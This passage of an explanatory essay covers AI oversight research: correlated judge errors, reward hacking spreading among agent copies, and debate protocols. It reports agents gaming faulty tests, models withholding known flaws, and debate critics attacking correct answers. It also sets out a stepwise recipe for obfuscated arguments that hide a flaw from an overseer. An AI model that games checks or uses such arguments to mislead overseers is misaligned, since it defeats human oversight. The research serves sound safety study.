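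Even these figures are too optimistic when the agent searches for exploits, because they assume that its outputs are a random sample. If the agent finds a type of output that all five copies misjudge and keeps producing it, the majority will be wrong every time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the errors of real AI judges overlap. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculated that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, which here gives 10 / 2.89. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than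 4.8. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges, even when different companies had made them.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to correct for accuracy when they measure similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually do so on 91%, a common measure of similarity gives them a score of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, meaning half of the largest possible excess over chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. With it, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern,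 and more overlap between models that share a developer or basic design.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether this similarity affects judging. Nine AI judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. One judge, from the Qwen family of models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

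Some of the correlation arises because better models are also more similar to the judges, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This similarity effect matters for amplification because no model is more similar to an agent than its own copy. When the agent writes a wrong answer that seems right to it, its copies will probably find it convincing for the same reason.

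Using different models does not fully solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put questions about Colombian law to 15 models and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but majority voting could not reliably identify it.

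Judges that work in different ways may still not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, on marking work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes, and language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's most confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, a habit of reading the criteria too literally, or human markers who disagreed about the right answer. If the cause was disagreement among the markers, some of the shared errors may have been correct judgments.

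Copies are still useful despite shared errors of this size. A panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges is better than one judge, and the copies in an amplified overseer usually divide up the work instead of all answering the same question. But copies help least on outputs that exploit a weakness they all share, and training on the overseer's ratings will tend to find those outputs.

### Asking a model to criticise its own work

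Copies may do better if the overseer asks them what is wrong with an output instead of whether it is good. If they vote, the overseer will not learn of a fault that only one copy noticed, whereas a specific criticism gives the overseer something to check. For example, a person who could not have spotted a false date in an essay can look it up once a copy has pointed it out.

Saunders and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2022 by training language models to write criticisms of summaries. The criticisms helped people find faults they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own work, even though their work was harder to fault. This suggests that the ability to find faults can grow along with the ability to produce good work, which is encouraging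 for amplification.

They also found signs that models knew about problems they left out of their criticisms, so asking a copy for criticism doesn't guarantee informed oversight. The copy may be reluctant to find fault, and Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own outputs when acting as judges.

By 2026, AI reviewers were very good at recognising some kinds of cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Some agents instead broke their instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. An AI reviewer read 172 of these programs and approved only one.

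This is a much better result than the research on shared errors would suggest, but the cheats were easy to recognise. The instructions specified exactly what was forbidden, and the reviewer could see all the code. The agents had also not been trained with rewards for getting past this reviewer, the pressure that worried Dai and Turner.

### When copies learn from one another's cheating

Recognising an exploit may not stop copies of the agent from using it if they can see it. In Vaid's experiment with the reviewer, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, although the reviewer had rejected almost all the cheats they saw. The rejections marked the cheats as wrong, but the agents could still see from the code how to pass the test.

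The study covered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced the share who copied it from 96% to 68%. An overseer that corrects its mistake later therefore prevents only some of the copying.

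Cheating also spread when nobody had approved it. Vaid set up 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one neighbour who cheated, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. These agents were solving problems, and the study did not test whether a judge becomes more lenient after reading a cheat. The results are still relevant to an overseer made of copies, because the copies may have to attempt parts of a task themselves to check it. The safest arrangement would be fresh copies that share no record. But the teams of copies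 that did best in Wang and colleagues' experiments could all read a shared forum, so separating the copies might make the overseer both safer and less capable.

Cheating spread among all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested and both open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Copies of a model like that could be useful overseers for this kind of exploit, but the study tested only one Anthropic model, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

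Honest copies could also reduce cheating by warning the others. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning two did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

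## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find

In Vaid's experiments, honest copies reduced cheating by telling their teammates which test was faulty. A copy can give such a warning only if it knows where the fault is. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal error that neither its author nor its opponent can locate.

Suppose an agent argues that an old bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. It gives two reasons: the builders used the stronger of two grades of steel, and a bridge of this design can carry 40 tonnes if it has the stronger steel. The copies that help the overseer have learned from thousands of other bridges that one like this can't carry nearly that much. They know at least one of the reasons is false, but they can't tell which. A hundred copies do no better than one, because they all lack the same fact. If the overseer questions either reason, the agent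 can defend it with two more of the same kind.

The copies can tell the person who combines their reports that the conclusion is wrong, but they can't identify a flaw for that person to check. If the person trusts them anyway, the overseer would depend on the unchecked opinions of the system it is supposed to check. A dishonest copy could also make the same vague objection to a sound argument.

### Debate and the hope behind it

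Researchers ran into this problem while working on debate, a method that trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The agents are normally copies of one model, so the model should learn to give answers it can defend against itself.

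"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only that last point, without comparing the prices, beaches and weather of both places. If Alice had a better objection, she would have used it, so a single line of argument between two strong debaters is evidence about the whole tree of possible points and replies. Similarly, a novice at Go can't judge a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and count the score at the end.

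All this depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of an argument, while the opponent needs to find only one weak spot.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to split her total, and says that 95 are below 500 and 74 are above. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 73, so he picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. For primes below a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

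Irving and colleagues also proved a general result in which a computer program stands in for the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at a manageable rate as the question gets longer. Alone, it can answer only fairly easy questions. If it checks answers proposed by an AI system, it can also handle questions whose answers come with a quickly checked proof, such as a completed Sudoku. If it judges debates, it can handle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long.

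The proof relies on the known fact that every question in PSPACE can be expressed as a game. The question becomes whether there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, with the judge satisfied at the end. Alice can win the debate exactly when the answer is yes.

The theorem would let a weak overseer supervise a far stronger agent, but it assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must always know which half has the false total. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

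Debate is closely related to amplification. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan in 2021 that the two debaters internally have the same kind of question tree that amplification uses, but follow only one path down it, until they reach a statement a person can check.

### The experiments with people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used people in place of AI systems to test whether honesty has the advantage. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the first results in *Writeup* (2020). Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

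The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose such a high target because they wanted to show a clear advantage for honesty, which a small improvement over guessing would not have done.

Debaters at first wrote whatever they liked, and this did not work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or change the subject. The team therefore introduced a fixed procedure:

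1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the other's objections.
4. One disputed objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. The judge decides the debate on the final round, which should concern one very narrow claim.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, one argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so water would spill over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when questioned about the displacement, and the ice and air together when questioned about the spill. Each claim was defensible under one meaning, but the argument needed both to hold under the same meaning.

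The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which an AI debater's opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made a claim. The copy would not know which part of the argument was under attack, so it could not choose the convenient meaning. Human debaters can't be copied, so they either went back and replayed the debate if an answer surprised their opponent or called in a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

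By the end of 2020, the team also had rules against other tricks. If a debater's claims were each true but misleading together, the opponent could make that the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from asking the same question forever, the rules deducted a few points from a debater who chose the next subject. An honest debater who found a real flaw would win the points back. The team also tested prospective judges' attention and critical reasoning, because some of the first online workers had judged carelessly.

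### How to build an argument nobody can fault

The remaining problem had already appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. Barnes knew that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

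A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But the team did not want to depend on judges weighing two large arguments against each other, because judges who don't understand a subject do this poorly. The team used debate to give judges one small claim to decide instead.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a general method for constructing such arguments:

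1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if people accepted it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
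5. Defend each of those two points in the same way.

After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false answer follows easily.

Formal logic gives an exact version. Let F be a false statement that the debater has to defend, and A a statement as likely to be true as false. The debater makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and in formal logic the second counts as true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

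A judge has little chance of finding the one false step in a long argument. If the argument has 1,000 steps, checking 20 at random finds the false one 2% of the time, and the judge would have to check 500 for an even chance. An opponent who knew where the false step was could lead the judge to it in about ten rounds by halving the argument each time. An opponent who didn't know would have to guess the correct half in every round, which would happen about once in a thousand debates.

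Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from arithmetic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, which nobody had managed to find. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater applies a standard test that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number k and makes two claims:

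- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below k.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above k.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always say which could find a factor in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly halving the range. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest argument contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Either debate ends with a single narrow claim that one side calls certain and the other calls very probable. That claim is always true if the argument is honest and almost always true if it is dishonest.

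Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could probably convince a judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, while giving little weight to anyone's failure to find a factor. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on known hard problems. The physics arguments worried them more because those arguments had no such warning sign.

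### Why a sound argument looks the same

Honest debaters need long arguments too. An expert may see at once that an answer is right, but a judge without the expert's concepts needs each intuition spelled out in simpler steps. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics questions, they reached around 30 statements before expanding half of the argument tree.

An argument of this kind may also fail if any one of its steps is wrong. The debaters' biggest disagreement at the bottom of the honest trees was over a statement that one side called practically certain and the other called 96% likely. Even a difference this small matters in a long argument. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely, it has only a 29% chance of holding, and at 99% each the chance is still only 74%. To side with the honest debater, judges would often have needed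 to be at least 99% sure of a statement about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The judge needs a rule for arguments in which nobody has found a mistake. Accepting them all rewards obfuscated arguments, but rejecting them all punishes honest debaters whenever the truth takes many steps to explain, and removes most of the benefit of having a strong debater.

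Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is dishonest. A dishonest argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest debater often has to present a different argument too, because the judge would not follow the original. An expert may also feel that an argument approaches a problem in a suspiciously messy way. Barnes told Filan that this might work in mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, but that Barnes had no idea what a reasonable strategy would look like in quantum physics. Even an expert whose feeling was reliable would have to justify it to the judge, and might have only long experience to offer as a reason.

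Checking enough steps would distinguish sound arguments from obfuscated ones. But developers who can check that many steps don't need a debate, because the debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

### What this means for amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought that obfuscated arguments probably limit iterated amplification as well as debate, even though an amplified overseer can send copies down many branches of the tree and debate follows only one path. Replying to a reader, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a way of splitting up a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer.

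For example, H could ask whether a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asking a copy of the agent about each range. Each copy searches for a while, finds nothing and answers that there is no factor. If the number is the product of two primes, at least 998 of those answers are right. H combines them and concludes that the number is prime, and training teaches the next agent to give the same answer. If H had asked the copies to run the standard test, the conclusion would have been correct. But H sees only a set of plausible subanswers in both cases, and according to Barnes, H can't always tell a bad split from a good one without working through the entire tree of subquestions.

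If the copies can't settle the steps they examine, asking how sure they are won't help H tell a flawed argument from a sound one. Suppose 1,000 copies each examine one step of an argument and each reports a 0.1% chance that the step is wrong. If those chances are independent, the argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, so H should be suspicious. But the copies would report the same doubts about a sound argument.

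Adding copies helps when each copy can settle its own step. A thousand copies would then find the one bad step in a 1,000-step argument, and the only objection would be the compute required. But the number of steps to check grows quickly when each step needs a long argument of its own. If each of the 1,000 steps takes another 1,000 to justify, a complete check covers a million steps, or a billion with one more level.

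*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, describes this situation formally. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps by using learned shortcuts that a person could follow only if each were expanded into many smaller steps. With 1,000 shortcuts that expand into 1,000 steps each, a debater, Alice, could hope to write out only the shortcuts and the expansion of the one that her opponent, Bob, disputes, or 2,000 steps in total. But if Alice fills her argument with answers that neither debater knows to be right or wrong, Bob can't tell which one to dispute. Checking the argument then requires expanding every shortcut, which takes a million steps.

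The researchers had hoped that debate could handle problems beyond the complexity class PSPACE, because cross-examination extends the theoretical result to a larger class. Barnes and Christiano now believed that debaters with realistic computing power could justify a conclusion only if they could write down the whole argument for the judge to check, possibly by random sampling. They concluded that people can trust an argument in two situations.

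In one case, the argument is small enough, compared with the computation available in training, that a search would find a single flaw. Debate and amplification keep some of their value here, because the argument may still be far too long for an unaided person to check.

The other is when the argument is robust, so that a few mistakes would not overturn it. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 of its steps are wrong, 20 random checks will expose a failed argument at least 88% of the time. A case that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be robust in this way, but a chain of deductions usually isn't.

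Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in a conclusion even though they could never write down a complete argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model would have to claim that the rule did well on both the first and second halves of the training data, and its opponent would have to say which claim was false, but neither debater remembers the data in enough detail to know.

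Copies that recognise a dangerous plan only from such rules of thumb may therefore be unable to show the overseer what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or for ways to trust what models learn from data without debating each case.

### How often the problem arises

The 2020 work did not measure how often obfuscated arguments succeed. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes told Filan that the team had mostly written a number of these arguments and looked them over, and had not shown robustly by experiment that the strategy works. Barnes did not think other people should necessarily be convinced. The people who wrote the examples also had little practice at it, and an AI system trained to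 win debates might be much better.

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of 19 people at New York University, most of them undergraduates on its debate team. They argued over questions about short science fiction stories before judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the 154 debates between people, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be lying. The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem.

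They also classified why the judges made mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Only 4% were hard for an attentive judge to follow.

However, the stories made obfuscation difficult. Debaters could often settle a dispute with a quotation, and they revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. Two people who disagree about the pressure in a pipe have no such passage to quote. The judges could also question the debaters, while judges under the OpenAI team's fixed procedure only read the arguments and gave a verdict. The researchers acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed stronger strategies, and recommended watching for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions.

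*FindTheFlaws* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments among the pressures on debaters that are likely to get worse as questions become harder. It provides a partial way to test this with a collection of difficult problems that have both correct and flawed solutions, with the errors marked. Researchers can use it to check whether an overseer finds the actual error or only senses that a solution is wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) suggests that the problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere. It also found that letting models reason before answering did little to improve their judgement of critiques. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the debate itself could go wrong.

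The discussion of the 2024 post suggests the answer depends on the type of question. One participant thought weak forms of the problem are common. If someone asks for the best holiday destination, Alice can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. Giving Bob more computing time deals with most such cases, because he can keep searching and see whether the answer changes. Factoring is much harder, because a search that is 99% complete may have found nothing.

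Another participant thought that strong obfuscated arguments might often be hard to construct, and that this difficulty might be provable. A dishonest debater has to spread the doubt thinly over many steps, which is easy when the argument is about a number's factors, but a lie about most subjects may soon contradict itself. Developers could then rely on debate wherever such a proof existed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead changes the rules of the debate, and gives a guarantee for honest debaters whose arguments meet a condition called stability.

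## Debate rules designed to withstand obfuscated arguments

Older debate rules let a dishonest debater hide a flaw in a long argument because they allow steps that nobody in the debate can check, such as the claim that a huge number has no factor in a certain range. Later designs either ban these steps or let the opponent express doubt about them without having to identify the false one.

### Writing out every step

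Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, chose the ban. In the simplest version of their debate:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps, each small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind documents such as laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and paying experts to read every draft would be far too expensive.

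The obfuscated argument about the huge number fails under these rules. A person can't judge "there is no factor in this range" in one step, so Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor, and there are far too many. If she includes a false step instead, Bob will find it, because he can check every step himself.

People often disagree, so the full version has Alice predict what share of them would accept a step. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she expects 75% of people to say it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

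Small errors in these percentages can add up over a long argument. The number of ratings the judge needs therefore grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer changes when people's judgements change slightly. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the method saves work only if K is well below 100. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a related measure, the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. It suggests that a few human judgements may be enough even for complex tasks.

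The main drawback is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge, which could take far too long if she relies on learned shortcuts. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict people's judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if those judgements are sometimes wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a later attempt to let debaters keep their shortcuts. One debater, Bob, would test whether the other, Alice, can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch the copy if it claims to know and gets it wrong.

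This works only if Bob can invent questions that have known answers and look exactly like the real ones. He can't do this for some problems, such as the "proof of work" puzzles that some cryptocurrencies use, where inventing a puzzle with a known answer can be as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that they would need to show that the test questions were as hard as the real ones, and that they did not know how.

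### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving, with four other researchers, took a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob no longer has to find the false part of an argument. He estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
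2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few parts that together would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they fit together. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which parts to treat as true, and so whether the claim follows. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
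5. Alice picks one part, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that part.
6. Once the parts are small enough, a person judges the last one. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes rise with each round.

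Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. Both debaters know from a standard test that it is the product of two different primes, but neither can find them. Alice splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which one.

Under the new rules, Bob gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime and 90% that each range is free of factors, adding that exactly one of the ten claims is false. His estimates agree with one another, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then has to pick a range and bet against his 90%. If a person could check that range straight away, the results would be:

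| Alice's bet on a range picked at random | No factor in the range (9 times in 10) | Factor in the range (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's 90% is too low | gains 0.1 | loses 0.9 | 0 |
| Bob's 90% is too high | loses 0.1 | gains 0.9 | 0 |

Splitting the range into ten smaller ones does not help her, because Bob puts each of those at 99% and her average gain is still zero.

If Alice knew which range contained the factor, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9 every time. But Bob has the same abilities as Alice, so he could also work out where the factor was and give that range a low probability. Alice can gain only from knowing something that Bob can't find out.

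### The guarantee that depends on stability

The main theorem has two parts, the first of which is about rejecting false claims. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs somewhat more computation and keeps her average reward for wrong answers close to zero, even if she splits the question into parts that nobody can settle.

The second part, which is about accepting true claims, needs two further assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

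Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the question is what most studies show. An opponent would have to discredit about 15 of the 60, or a quarter, to remove the majority. Doubts of 25% about each study could therefore overturn the conclusion completely, so ρ is 4. Doubts of 5% about each study would make the conclusion at most 20% likely to be wrong.

A proof that needs all ten steps to be right is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong every time, a doubt of only 10% about each step reduces the probability of the conclusion to zero, so ρ is 10.

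Suppose Alice honestly offers such a proof of a true claim. Bob can lie and say the claim is false, each step is 90% likely to be right, and exactly one is wrong. These are the same estimates he gave honestly in the factoring example, and they are just as consistent. Alice picks a step and correctly says 90% is too low, but she gains only 0.1. If the designers had allowed for a ρ of 2, an honest Bob would have lost 0.25 to her, so he would do better by lying. With one more round of splitting, he would lose only 0.01 by lying.

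The designers could instead allow for a ρ of 10, which would make honesty Bob's best choice again. But Alice's reward for a correct answer would then be so small that training would need roughly as many debates as if Bob picked parts at random. With ten parts and three rounds of splitting, that is on the order of 1,000 debates, compared with on the order of eight for an argument with a ρ of 2.

The researchers accept that their rules reject some true claims. They think this is the safer kind of error, and that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on combining many rough judgements very precisely. They suggest that AI systems could prove mathematical claims in a language such as Lean and use this kind of debate only for claims that rest on evidence.

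The first guarantee has practical limits too. Bob's computation generally grows about eightfold with each part Alice splits a claim into. Two parts multiply it by 64 and ten parts by about a billion, so she can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it consults the true answers, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find something similar. The researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a well-prepared opponent.

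An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected proof appeared in July 2026.

Bob also has to know whatever Alice knows, which is again the condition of informed oversight. One of the researchers said in a discussion of the work that Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if the two are similar and he can read her thoughts or see the same information. This argument fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob.

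### How much the result changes

In the same discussion in 2025, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the title a little misleading, because the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 work. The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

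One of the researchers asked whether Barnes already thought obfuscation was a problem only for accepting true claims, in which case a guarantee about rejecting false ones would be new mainly to other people. Barnes said yes, since a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The new rules still reject honest arguments that look obfuscated along with the dishonest ones.

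The two sides agree on what the theorem proves but disagree about how many honest arguments are stable. The researchers had said that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Three studies that share a data set may look like three pieces of evidence but provide little more than one.

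Barnes saw two ways the problem might turn out to be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may rarely come up, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought that the people in the 2020 experiments might have done better by looking for independent lines of evidence. Second, there may be a way to determine during a debate whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw. For example, someone who understands why the standard test for primes works can quickly check any step in its proof, even if the proof is long and every step matters, but nobody can do the same for the ranges of factors.

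Another reader argued that Alice can exploit biases in the person who gives the final verdict. If people consistently find gloomy claims less believable, she can word the parts of her argument so that Bob loses whether he gives the true probability or predicts the biased verdict. A researcher called systematic human error a big issue, and the 2026 version lists it as an open problem.

### Trials with AI debaters and weaker judges

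Experiments with language models have mostly used simpler debates than these theories describe. They compare debate to having the judge decide without help, or to consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models use quotations as evidence to argue about stories that the judge could not read. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But a quotation could settle many of these disputes, as in the New York University study, so an obfuscated argument had little chance of working.

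Later that year, Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat a weaker model answering alone. Obfuscated arguments might explain some of the weak results, but accuracy figures alone can't show whether they do.

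*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the next step, a project led by Samuel Arnesen that trained models to win debates. The judge could again see the stories only through quotations. Julian Michael, who worked on the project, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that an earlier AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so the team trained a better-calibrated one. Debate was then the only method in which the judge's accuracy improved significantly as the debaters got stronger. The quotations limited this test in the same way as Khan's.

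Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge scored about 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, although one of those gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no significant difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument did not help. An obfuscated argument was unlikely to succeed here, because a critic could often refute a program with a single failing input.

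Two 2026 projects trained models through debate on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues found that solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to attack correct ones harshly and without basis. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in its last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

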